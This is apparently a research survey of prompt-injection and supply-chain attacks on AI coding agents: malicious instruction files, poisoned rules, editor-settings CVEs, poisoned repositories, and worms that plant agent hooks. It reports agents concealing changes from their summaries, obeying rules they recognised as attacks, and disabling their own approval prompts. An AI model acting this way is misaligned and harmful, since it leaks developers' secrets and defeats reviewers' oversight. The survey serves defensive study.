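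Saban also varied the instructions given to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model resisted every attack it faced, even with no safety guidance or when the system prompt encouraged it to follow notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance came from training, not a protective prompt.

The coding test used skills containing hidden attempts to send the developer's code or passwords elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the most effective type of malicious skill in all 40 trials. GPT-5.4 followed the type most effective against it in 79 of 100 trials, and averaged 66.8% across six types.

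Attacks on Claude succeeded in 40 of 120 attempts, an average of 33.3% over three types of skill. Unusually, all 40 successes came from one type, which Claude obeyed every time. That type hid the theft in a long checklist of legitimate work.

Saban suggests that developers have trained models heavily against attacks in web pages and much less against malicious skills. That is plausible, but the tests also differ in whether the agent should obey the text. A user loads a skill for the agent to follow, so obeying it is normally correct, whereas a web page is only material to read. Scoring also differed, with software checking for marker text and specific actions in the browser test and a judge model reading the transcript in the coding test. The comparison does show that a browser test score cannot substitute for a test of coding agents.

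### Are better models solving the problem?

Newer models are probably better at resisting instructions hidden in the text they read. Saban reports that on Anthropic's internal browser test, attacks succeeded 49.36% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against the next version, Sonnet 4.6. Coding results have improved too. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without additional safeguards.

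In June, Claude Fable 5 had a failure rate of 0.41% in Anthropic's coding tests, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The tests used adaptive attacks, which the attacker changed in response to earlier failures, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, the model in Saban's study, and Anthropic singled out its resistance to prompt injection.

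On this view, the problem described in the academic studies is shrinking faster than researchers can publish. *AutoRedClaw* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the companies that make them had both released much stronger models by November 2026. Cheap automated attacks also help defenders, who can train models against them before release. A model does not need a technical barrier between instructions and data if it understands the situation well enough to know that no developer fixing a test would want their keys sent to a stranger. Companies trust people with passwords even though people can't separate instructions from data perfectly either.

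Attackers can also adapt. Maloyan and Namiot report results from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked six systems for detecting injections. The developers of those systems had reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through. When Nasr and colleagues optimised their attacks against each system, between 78% and 93% got through. Maloyan and Namiot's mistake about AIShellJack is a reason to treat the exact percentages with care. The six systems were also filters separate from the model, so the results do not show that a well-trained model would fail as badly.

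A public competition, whose results Nguyen and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence about models. Participants successfully attacked all 13 models, including leading ones with defences in place, and produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios.

Fable 5's 0.41% comes from an Anthropic test that included adaptive attacks, and it is the best evidence for the optimistic view. The remaining doubt is whether the result would hold in other settings, and earlier models give reason for caution. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect coding score but failed 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts the figure was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

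If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The attacker needed far more, which suggests that the attack succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still work nearly every time in a few situations, as it did with the malicious skills in Saban's study.

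The results for Opus 4.6 also complicate Saban's explanation. Opus resisted attacks while coding but failed in a graphical interface, whereas Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks in a browser but failed while coding. Neither kind of work is consistently safer, and the details of the test seem to matter more than whether it is labeled "coding" or "browser".

OpenAI's models still resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The later GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% and 2.87%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests can arrive through emails and web pages as well as code repositories, so these rates are not specific to coding. But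 they suggest that models refuse hostile users much more reliably than they detect hostile text in the material they are working with.

A failure rate that is low for any one user can still be enough for an attacker who plants text in a popular project, because the attacker does not care which developer's agent obeys it. If a planted instruction worked on 3.77% of the 1,000 agents that read it, about 38 would obey.

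Better models have made these attacks harder, and in some coding tests much harder. But the risk remains as long as models sometimes fail, and every large test so far has found failures in some setting. A failure rate of 0.41% is impressive for a model's judgement but would be poor for a file permission, which people expect to work every time.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Researchers tested GPT-5.4 in several ways during 2026, and its failure rate ranged from zero to 79%. Because results for the same model can vary this much between tests, comparing the percentages doesn't show that one agent is safer than another, or that attacks became less effective between 2025 and 2026.

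| Test of GPT-5.4 | Attacks | How the researchers judged success | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saban, simulated websites | Hand-written text on web pages | Marker text and recorded actions | 0% (combined with Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Li and colleagues, using the older benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Fixed sets from earlier research | Each benchmark's own checks | At most 1% |
| Li and colleagues, SeClaw (a personal agent designed for security) | Cases that had worked on a trial agent | State of files and applications afterwards | 9.3% planting, 6.7% acting |
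| Nguyen and colleagues, command-line harness | All suitable combinations of tasks and attacks | Judge model; automatic checks | 12.6%; 19.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Codex | Cases that had worked on a trial agent | State of files and applications afterwards | 65% planting, 65% acting |
| Saban, coding agent with skills | Six types of hand-written malicious skill | Judge model reading the transcript | 66.8% average, 79% for the most effective type |

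The choice of attacks explains part of the spread in rates. Li and colleagues discarded attacks that failed on their trial agent, which raises the rate. Using a fixed set from an older benchmark lowers it if developers have since trained their models against similar attacks. The harness also affects the rate. GPT-5.4 was about seven times as likely to fail a planting case in Codex as in SeClaw. SeClaw achieved its low rate partly by being less useful, completing only 39.3% of the legitimate tasks in those cases.

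The scoring method can change which of two models appears safer, even within one study. In *INFUSE*, the judge model's scoring gave failure rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The automatic checks gave 19.6% for GPT-5.4 and 7.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. An older model may also look safe because it lacks the skill to complete an attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 17.5% of its tasks when it was not under attack.

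The tests also differ in the number of attempts, since Liu and colleagues ran each AIShellJack payload once, whereas Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. A result of 0.41% is therefore more impressive from Anthropic's test than it would be from AIShellJack.

Comparisons are more informative when only one thing changes, as when Liu and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet in both Cursor and Copilot. Even those results apply only after hostile text has reached the agent. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, and the same is true of the other tests. To estimate that probability, researchers would also need to know how often developers' agents encounter planted instructions and what those agents are allowed to do.

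## Repository instruction files as an attack path

Agents load instruction files automatically and are supposed to follow them, so an attacker who can edit such a file only has to make a malicious instruction look like ordinary project advice.

### How agents find and rank the files

The table below shows which project files four common agents load and how each agent handles conflicting instructions. The first three rows are based on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Cursor's *Rules*.

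| Agent | Files it loads | When instructions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md in the current folder and every folder above it; one in a subfolder once the agent works on a file there | The model may follow either |
| Codex | At most one file per folder, from the project's root down to the current folder | Files nearer the current folder override earlier ones |
| Cursor | Rules that always apply, match the file in use or seem relevant; AGENTS.md in the root and subfolders | Team rules outrank project rules, which outrank the user's own; a nearer AGENTS.md outranks one farther up |
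| Copilot | Its own file in the .github folder; the nearest AGENTS.md at or above the file it is working on | It ignores any AGENTS.md farther up |

An instruction file's name no longer limits it to one product. Cursor reads CLAUDE.md the same way it reads AGENTS.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or the folders above it.

Codex and Cursor both rank a project's instructions above the developer's standing preferences, while Claude Code gives neither priority. OpenAI suggests that developers keep personal rules, such as one telling Codex to ask before adding new production dependencies, in a global file. Codex puts that file before the project's AGENTS.md, which overrides it because it comes later. A stranger's repository can therefore cancel a precaution that the developer meant to apply everywhere.

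Under the Agentic AI Foundation's guidance for AGENTS.md, the developer's current request should take priority over any instruction file, but a malicious setup step planted in a file rarely conflicts with that request. The priority order also works only if the model follows it. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, the same type used for the developer's own prompts, and Anthropic describes the file as context rather than enforced configuration.

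A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away. The first time a project imports files from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists them and asks for approval. Anthropic added this check to protect developers from files that others commit to a shared project. Imports from inside the working folder load without approval, so someone who reads only the main file may miss most of the instructions.

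### How common the files are

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular GitHub repositories in October 2026. Each had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. An AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file was in the root folder of 26.3% of them. The share rose from 23.2% in the least popular tier to 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars.

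The median project had 818 words of instructions, and a tenth of projects had more than 3,010. About 74% of the directives gave no reason. An estimated 72.6% of the projects had rules about building and delivering the software, where an instruction to install something would fit naturally. The 72.6% figure is rough because language models sorted the rules by topic, and Zarzycki's own labels matched theirs for at most half of a small sample.

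The census measures exposure to other people's instructions, but Zarzycki did not test whether any of them were malicious. It leaves out projects with fewer than 1,000 stars, which would include most new malicious ones. An attacker can also add an instruction file to a project that never had one, so more than 26.3% of projects could carry an attack. The census suggests that a malicious rule would be hard to notice, because most legitimate rules are also unexplained commands.

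Reviewers may also have several instruction files to compare. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam et al., 2026) studied 1,000 repositories to which AI agents had submitted changes. Among the more popular projects with instruction files, 42.2% kept more than one format. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections compared, 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, an application for recording location history, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different formatting tools. Such differences can be innocent, but a developer who checks only one file may miss the instructions a colleague's agent will follow.

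### Malicious projects and shared rules

The most direct method is to publish a project with a malicious instruction file. Backslash Security, a security vendor, describes a repository whose AGENTS.md resembles normal project configuration. A developer clones it and asks Codex to fix a bug. Codex fixes the bug but also leaks credentials from the developer's machine, and the terminal output looks the same as in a clean run. These credentials can include the developer's token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. With that token, the attacker could publish malicious packages under the developer's name.

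The AIShellJack tests measured how often agents follow a hostile rules file once a project is open, but an attacker must first persuade someone to open the project. Google Cloud describes a real malicious project that was disguised as a coding challenge. It used a malicious task setting rather than an instruction file, but the same disguise would work for both.

Developers may also add a hostile file to a project themselves. Cursor can import rules from any GitHub repository the user can access and sync them into a project. If the sync picks up later changes, whoever wrote the rules can change them after the developer has read them.

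In March 2025, Pillar Security demonstrated an attack it called the "Rules File Backdoor". Its researchers hid instructions in a rules file so that a model would read them but a person viewing the file would not see them. Cursor and Copilot then generated web pages that loaded a script from an attacker's site, and did not mention the script in their replies to the user.

Popular projects seem to rarely copy instruction files wholesale. Zarzycki found that 1.0% of the projects' instructions were near-duplicates of another owner's file, and 3.4% shared a paragraph with the files of at least two other owners. Developers may copy more freely in small or private projects, which the census did not cover.

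### PackHallu

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a poisoned rules file could make an agent use the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. Language models sometimes invent package names, which researchers call package hallucination. In this attack, the attacker chooses the name and publishes a real package under it, so running the agent's code also runs the attacker's.

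The researchers' program, PackHallu, uses a language model to propose wordings for the hostile passage. The program tries them on a simulated coding agent, and the model revises the most successful ones. This does not require access to the victim's agent. Wang and colleagues put the finished passage at the start of an ordinary rules file and turned off the agents' confirmation prompts. Their test packages were harmless and came from a private registry.

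In the main test, agents using five openly available models wrote short programs and imported the attacker's package in 79.29% of the cases where they would normally have used the genuine one. The altered program ran and used the attacker's package in 67.68% of the cases where the normal program would have worked.

Wang and colleagues describe the import rate as more than five times that of a hand-written attack, which averaged 14.99%. But TAP, an older automatic method, averaged about 45% across the same combinations of models and packages, so the import rate was less than twice that of the best alternative.

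The main test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers had tuned each passage on the same kind of agent they then attacked. When they reused a passage against other products, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 imported the package in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on which package it replaced, and Cursor did so in 69% to 98%.

On 43 tasks that involved reorganising existing projects, the average fell to 18.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra code in the context, which made the hostile passage a smaller part of what the model read. These tasks are closer to everyday work with a coding agent than the short programs are, but the sample is small.

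The researchers also read Claude Code's record of its work on 87 tasks that normally use NumPy, a common mathematics package. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of those, the agent restated the planted rule and followed it. In three, it recognised the rule as an attack and followed it anyway. In 33 of the failed attacks, the agent imported the attacker's package, found that it was not installed and went back to NumPy. In 16, it became suspicious and refused. Claude Code therefore initially accepted the substitution in 60 of the 87 tasks, and more attacks failed because the package was not installed than because the agent refused.

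More capable models were more vulnerable when the harness stayed the same, probably because they followed rules files more faithfully. General improvements in models therefore offer limited protection. Better instruction-following helps whoever controls the instruction file, including an attacker, unless the model also gets better at judging which instructions to reject.

Wang and colleagues then gave five injection detectors 100 ordinary rules files and 100 poisoned ones.

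| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

PIShield arguably offered the best balance, but its false alarms would be a serious problem if hostile files are rare. Among 1,000 files, one of them hostile, it would wrongly flag about 110. Rules files are difficult for detectors because they look for instructions to an AI, and a benign rules file consists almost entirely of such instructions.

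### A dependency that writes the file

An attacker can also create an instruction file through a package the project uses. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security researchers wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that printed a greeting. The developer asked Codex only to change the greeting.

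When the library ran during the build, it checked whether it was inside Codex's environment and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to report it. Codex added the delay, along with a comment asking any AI that summarised the change to leave the delay out. The pull request summary did not mention the delay. The attack worked even though the researchers had turned off the agent's internet access.

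NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that conclusion "a fair assessment", since the malicious library could already run code, but argues that the ability to redirect an agent adds a new kind of risk.

The library could have edited the program directly, but using Codex meant the agent fit the change into the code and gave it an innocent description. A reviewer who read the changed lines could still have caught the delay. The added danger is therefore greatest for teams that rely on an agent's summaries.

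*Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) points out that the same method works with any build system that runs code while installing dependencies, including common ones for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. When the file takes effect depends on the agent. OpenAI now says Codex collects its instruction files once, when it starts, so a file added during a session might not take effect until the next one.

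Frameworks and tools sometimes add their own text to a project's instructions, so a changed instruction file after a build is not proof of an attack. Zarzycki found such text in 93 projects. In 44 of them, the text came from the development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, and warned models that their knowledge of the framework might be out of date.

### A file in the Downloads folder

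In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It directed Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, register an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install the package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The settings change was computer-wide, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, even in an unrelated project.

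Forever Security's researchers proposed that a website had delivered the file. Browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click, and operating systems that block unapproved programs do not block plain text. The researchers reproduced the attack with a page they built to do this, but the original attacker may have used a different method.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the program named in a malicious instruction file in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once in an isolated virtual machine. They also wrote a CLAUDE.md file to redirect Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, to a server they controlled. Claude Code complied about half the time. Nobody had found that version on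 a customer's machine.

According to Markovic, Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In March 2026 OpenAI recommended read-only access for folders outside version control, which would normally include Downloads. With read-only access, Codex should not have been able to change its settings without asking.

Claude Code loads instruction files from every folder above the current one, so a CLAUDE.md in Downloads would also apply to a project unpacked in a subfolder. Codex starts at the project's root, so it would not load an instruction file from Downloads if the project had its own Git repository.

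It is unclear how many developers are exposed. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but elsewhere in the same article it says half of the companies it measured have employees who use coding agents at all. Its customers are companies, so even the first figure could reflect a single employee at each. Forever Security also sells protection against this kind of attack.

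### When an instruction becomes an attack

Instruction files complicate the idea of indirect prompt injection, because users normally want their agents to follow the project's rules, whoever wrote them.

Suppose a rule tells agents to upload test logs, including the machine's environment variables, to a server. If the server belongs to a company and only its employees use the repository, the rule may be careless, but the company is entitled to make it. If a stranger clones the project, the same rule sends any access keys in the stranger's environment variables to that company. An outside contributor who slips in a similar rule through a pull request, naming a different server, attacks the owner and everyone else who uses the project.

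The agent may see almost identical text whether a contributor or the repository's owner wrote the rule. A contributor's rule normally has to pass the owner's review, but the owner's own rule may reach users without any independent check. The better test for an attack is whether the particular user, knowing what the rule does, would want the agent to follow it, since authorship alone does not settle the question.

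That test also helps with files that a user has chosen to trust. A developer who imports a style guide has agreed to rules about style, which doesn't include a hidden instruction to replace a package. If the developer reads and approves a rule that names a package, and the package later proves malicious, the agent has done what its user wanted. This is still an attack on the developer, but no improvement in separating instructions from data would have prevented it.

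The same sentence can have a different effect in a README than in an instruction file. An agent usually reads a README only if it decides to open it, and may treat the sentence as information, while AGENTS.md loads automatically as instructions. The difference disappears if a CLAUDE.md imports the README, because the README's contents then load as instructions too, even though the README itself has not changed.

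### Does trusting a repository include its instructions?

Vendors have generally expected users to guard against malicious instruction files. Cursor told Pillar Security that the risk from poisoned rules files was the users' responsibility, and GitHub replied that users must review Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. OpenAI similarly relies on the user's judgment for a project's settings and hooks, which, according to its *Advanced Configuration*, Codex loads only after the user has trusted the project.

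Forever Security agrees that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. It compares an agent that follows AGENTS.md to a browser that displays a phishing page, because both work as designed. Neither company had publicly responded to the research by 2 November, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*.

The vendors' position is strong when the developer was going to run the project's code anyway, because hostile code could do the same harm. Ignoring AGENTS.md would then add little protection and would leave the agent without useful guidance.

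Developers often open an unfamiliar project to decide whether to trust it. An agent can explain the code without running it, but the repository's instruction file may load before the agent reads any of that code. If the product asks at this point whether the developer trusts the project, the developer has to answer before knowing enough to decide.

After a developer trusts a folder, an update, a dependency or a website might also write text there that the developer never agreed to. Vendors could keep instruction files but have the agent's software ask for approval again when one appears or changes, and show the new text. The software could also stop the agent from editing its own global settings. Operating systems often record that a file came from the web, so the software could refuse to load such a file as instructions.

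These changes would probably have stopped the Downloads attack, but they would not stop a malicious owner whose file was there from the start. They would also produce some false alarms, since tools such as Next.js change instruction files for legitimate reasons.

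## Project settings, hooks and scripts that run code

A malicious line in AGENTS.md does nothing unless a model follows it. Projects also contain settings, hooks, editor tasks and test scripts. The editor, the agent's software or the user's own request triggers these, and the model may never receive their contents.

*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) distinguishes files that execute from files that instruct. The fake coding challenge mentioned in the previous section used the first kind, an editor task that fetched and ran code after someone opened the folder. The file reached VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, on 19 March 2026, and security engines did not detect it for several days. It consisted of valid settings that pointed to malicious code stored elsewhere.

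Success rates for prompt injection measure how often an agent follows hostile instructions, so they don't apply to a malicious hook, which works whenever the software runs it. Many attacks combine the two methods. Hostile text causes an agent to change a setting, and the new setting then runs code or removes a safeguard.

### Settings that act before the user agrees

Claude Code reads a project settings file that can define hooks, grant permissions and enable MCP servers. A stranger may have written that file, so Claude Code asks at startup whether the user trusts the folder. Two flaws let a project's settings take effect before the user answered.

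CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the folder. Check Point Research, which described the flaw in February 2026, found that a repository's settings could approve the repository's own MCP servers. Starting Claude Code in an attacker's folder was then enough to run the server's startup command while the trust prompt was still on the screen.

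CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key without running any command from the project. Project settings could change the internet address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code contacted that address before asking whether the user trusted the project. Those requests could include the API key, which identifies the account that pays for the model, so anyone who received the key could use the account.

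Companies have legitimate reasons to change this address, such as sending all requests through their own gateway. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two settings files on VirusTotal that sent Claude Code's traffic to outside proxy services without exploiting a software flaw. One of them also turned off error reports and cost warnings. Both contained an API key, so some people may have installed them deliberately, perhaps for cheaper access. Even then, the proxy's operator could read the user's prompts and code and alter the replies.

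Other agents have had similar problems. Liu and colleagues list CVE-2025-61260, a flaw in Codex, among those involving project configuration. In September 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and three other agents, according to Ankura's *AI Coding Assistants and Trusted Developer Tools Become New Security Targets*. The agents automatically processed settings in a project's hidden Git folder, and those settings could run commands without an approval prompt. Cloning normally creates fresh Git settings instead of copying the publisher's, so an attacker would usually have to deliver the project another way, such as in an archive.

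Anthropic's fixes make Claude Code wait for the user's answer, but the project's settings can still do harm because accepting the folder allows its hooks to run.

### Agents that widen their own permissions

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode for VS Code. Copilot could edit files in the open project without the user's approval, including the project's settings file, where one setting turned off approval prompts for commands. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a source file that made Copilot change that setting and then run the attacker's commands.

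The approval prompt was the safeguard for when the model obeyed hostile text, but the model could turn the prompt off by editing a file.

Rehberger and Microsoft identify the flaw as CVE-2025-53773. Liu and colleagues use CVE-2025-62222, but that number appears to belong to a separate flaw in Copilot Chat that Microsoft disclosed in November 2025.

Cursor had a narrower form of the same weakness. It asked for approval before editing an existing settings file of this kind, but not before creating one. In CVE-2025-54130, an agent following instructions in hostile text could create editor settings that ran the attacker's code. In CVE-2025-54135, the agent could use the same gap to add an MCP server, and Cursor would then run the server's start command. Liu and colleagues note that the hostile text for this second attack could arrive in a Slack message the user had not read.

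Both products treated writing a file as less dangerous than running a command. That is reasonable for most files, but a program that can write its own settings may be able to do anything those settings allow.

### Ordinary editor features and IDEsaster

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published "IDEsaster", a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI coding products, including the Copilot and Cursor settings flaws described above. Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the flaws had received CVE numbers.

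Marzouk argued that an agent can turn old, legitimate editor features into a means of attack. Many editors, for example, let users choose the program that checks code in a particular language. If an agent obeys hostile text and changes that setting to a file in the project, the editor will run the file the next time it checks code. No approval prompt for a terminal command appears, because the agent has only edited files.

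The schema downloads mentioned earlier work in a similar way, since an agent can exfiltrate stolen data by writing it into the schema's URL.

Editor makers designed these features for people who change their own settings. They had little reason to guard against a malicious code checker, because a developer who chose one would be attacking their own machine. Once an agent can edit the same settings after reading a stranger's text, every feature that starts a program or contacts a server needs a new security review.

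The next table compares the main flaws.

| Flaw | What the attack required | Did the model have to obey hostile text? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | The user started the agent in a hostile folder | No | Version 1.0.111; disclosed October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | The user started the agent in a hostile folder with an API key configured | No | Version 2.0.65; disclosed January 2026 |
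| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot | The agent read hostile text and could write to the settings file | Yes | Microsoft's August 2025 updates |
| CVE-2025-54130, Cursor | The agent read hostile text in a project that had no editor settings file | Yes | Version 1.3.9; disclosed August 2025 |
| Other IDEsaster flaws | The agent read hostile text and could write files that an editor feature used | Yes | Separate fixes by each vendor; Anthropic added a warning to Claude Code |

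### CIPR: ordinary tasks in poisoned repositories

Hostile code in a project can run without any flaw in the editor or agent if the user asks the agent to run the project. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such requests led an agent to run hostile code. Their benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java.

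The researchers added code to each repository to send a planted secret to a server they controlled. They changed a build configuration file for the setup task and a test file for the other tasks. The hostile code was in that file in half of the runs, and in the rest the file called a script deeper in the project.

The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4. It combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of skills and rules, which gave 1,920 runs across the repositories and the two kinds of attack. An attack succeeded if the server received the secret. A language model also read each transcript to judge whether the agent had warned the user, called the code suspicious or refused to run it.

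| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

The hostile code was in the test files for three of these tasks, yet it succeeded about five times as often when the user asked for the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. Zhu and colleagues explain that an agent reads and edits more selectively when fixing a bug, so it is less likely to run the poisoned file. A low rate for bug fixes therefore doesn't mean the agent was more careful.

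In a closer comparison of setup and testing, with slightly different overall rates, the agent raised a warning in 30.9% of setup runs but only 8.2% of test runs. In one pair of runs on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, the agent spotted a suspicious installation script during setup. When asked to run the tests, it read a poisoned test file, ran it and went on fixing failures without comment. The researchers suggest that agents treat build files as something to check but test files as something to run.

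Attacks failed in 55.3% of the test runs in this comparison, far more than the 8.2% in which the agent raised a warning. Most of the failures were probably due to chance, such as the agent never reaching the poisoned test.

Some of these attacks succeeded without persuading the agent, because it never opened the poisoned file. The agent opened the file in 86.4% of setup runs, and attacks succeeded in 26.4% of those. Since the overall success rate for setup was 29.6%, attacks must have succeeded in about half of the setup runs in which the agent did not open the file. For testing, the corresponding share is about 27%. In these successful attacks, the build or test software executed code that the model had not read, so better judgement about the file's contents could not have helped.

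Some runs included explicit security rules, such as a ban on executing unverified code. These rules produced more warnings but did not clearly lower the attack's success rate. The warnings often came after the hostile code had run and leaked the secret. The confidence intervals overlap, so the rules may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect.

The wording of the request mattered less than the task. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% compared with the standard wording. In Zhu and colleagues' case study, the agent avoided the attack after a short request because it did less work, making 37 tool calls and running two test commands, compared with 52 and six for the standard request. This conflicts with their suggestion elsewhere that vague requests make the agent explore more and find the poisoned files.

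Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another agent called OpenCode. Running the tests always had the highest success rate and the fewest warnings. Claude Code was the most resistant overall.

All of these agents could act without approval. The researchers ran each combination only once per repository and attack, and they tested only data theft. They did not have people do the tasks by hand, so CIPR shows which requests are dangerous in a poisoned project, but not how much of the danger comes from using an agent.

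### A payload outside the repository

An agent that reads every file before running anything can still miss code that arrives later. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, published in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems. They asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running, and by the end an attacker's server controlled a command line on the developer's machine.

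The project's package would not work until someone initialised it, and its error message gave the command to use. Claude Code installed the package, got the error and ran the command. This started a setup script that looked up a text record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names, and executed the text as a command. The attacker controlled the record. The terminal showed only two ordinary messages about setting up the project.

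Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, and Claude Code did follow text from the repository, but the instruction was an ordinary one that a developer would probably have followed too. The harm came from the script, so the attack worked without giving the model a suspicious instruction.

The attacker could replace the payload by editing the DNS record, without changing the repository, so an earlier clean scan would not cover the new payload. The script that fetched and executed the payload was in the project, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in saying that the repository contained no malicious code. A reviewer or scanner could flag any script that runs text from the internet, whatever the text contains.

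Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. That would have exposed the critical line in this case, but it would be harder in a large project, where one installation may run scripts from many packages. They report a single demonstration and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often Claude Code would have stopped to inspect the script.

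### Malware that installs itself in agent hooks

Criminals have used agent hooks in real attacks. Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that first appeared in the npm registry in September 2025, steals developers' credentials and uses them to infect more software packages. On 11 May 2026, a group called TeamPCP released a version known as Mini Shai-Hulud. Within five hours, the worm had published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages across npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*.

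Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how the worm uses an agent to stay on a machine. After a developer installs an infected package, the worm adds a session-start hook to Claude Code's project settings and an automatic task to VS Code's. Either one can run the worm's credential-stealing code again. The worm also searches the disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and adds the same entries there.

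The agent's software runs the hook before the developer types anything and without showing a prompt. The hook can also reach colleagues if the developer commits the settings to a shared repository.

Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that removing the infected package may not remove the worm, because the hook is in a separate settings file. A developer who uninstalls the package and changes the stolen passwords could have the new ones stolen at the start of the next session. Cleaning up therefore means checking the settings of every project on the machine.

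On 8 July 2026 npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default. Malware had often used these scripts to start. Less than a month later, according to *Shai-Hulud’s New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026), a new Shai-Hulud campaign was starting its code from editor and agent settings instead. Yassin and Rapoport present this as a response to npm's new default, which may be part of the explanation, but Mini Shai-Hulud was apparently using such hooks before npm's change.

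Another worm poisoned hundreds of npm packages in August and planted hooks for Claude Code and VS Code, as The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) reports. Google's threat researchers have seen related methods from a group they call UNC6780. Its malware hid files in coding assistants' project folders and added commands that run automatically at startup or during a build, according to SecurityBrief US.

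The same group put text in code comments that was meant to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. Security Boulevard (2026) lists this tactic in a version of Shai-Hulud called Hades. An attack that runs on the developer's machine without influencing any model can therefore still try to influence the model that checks the code.

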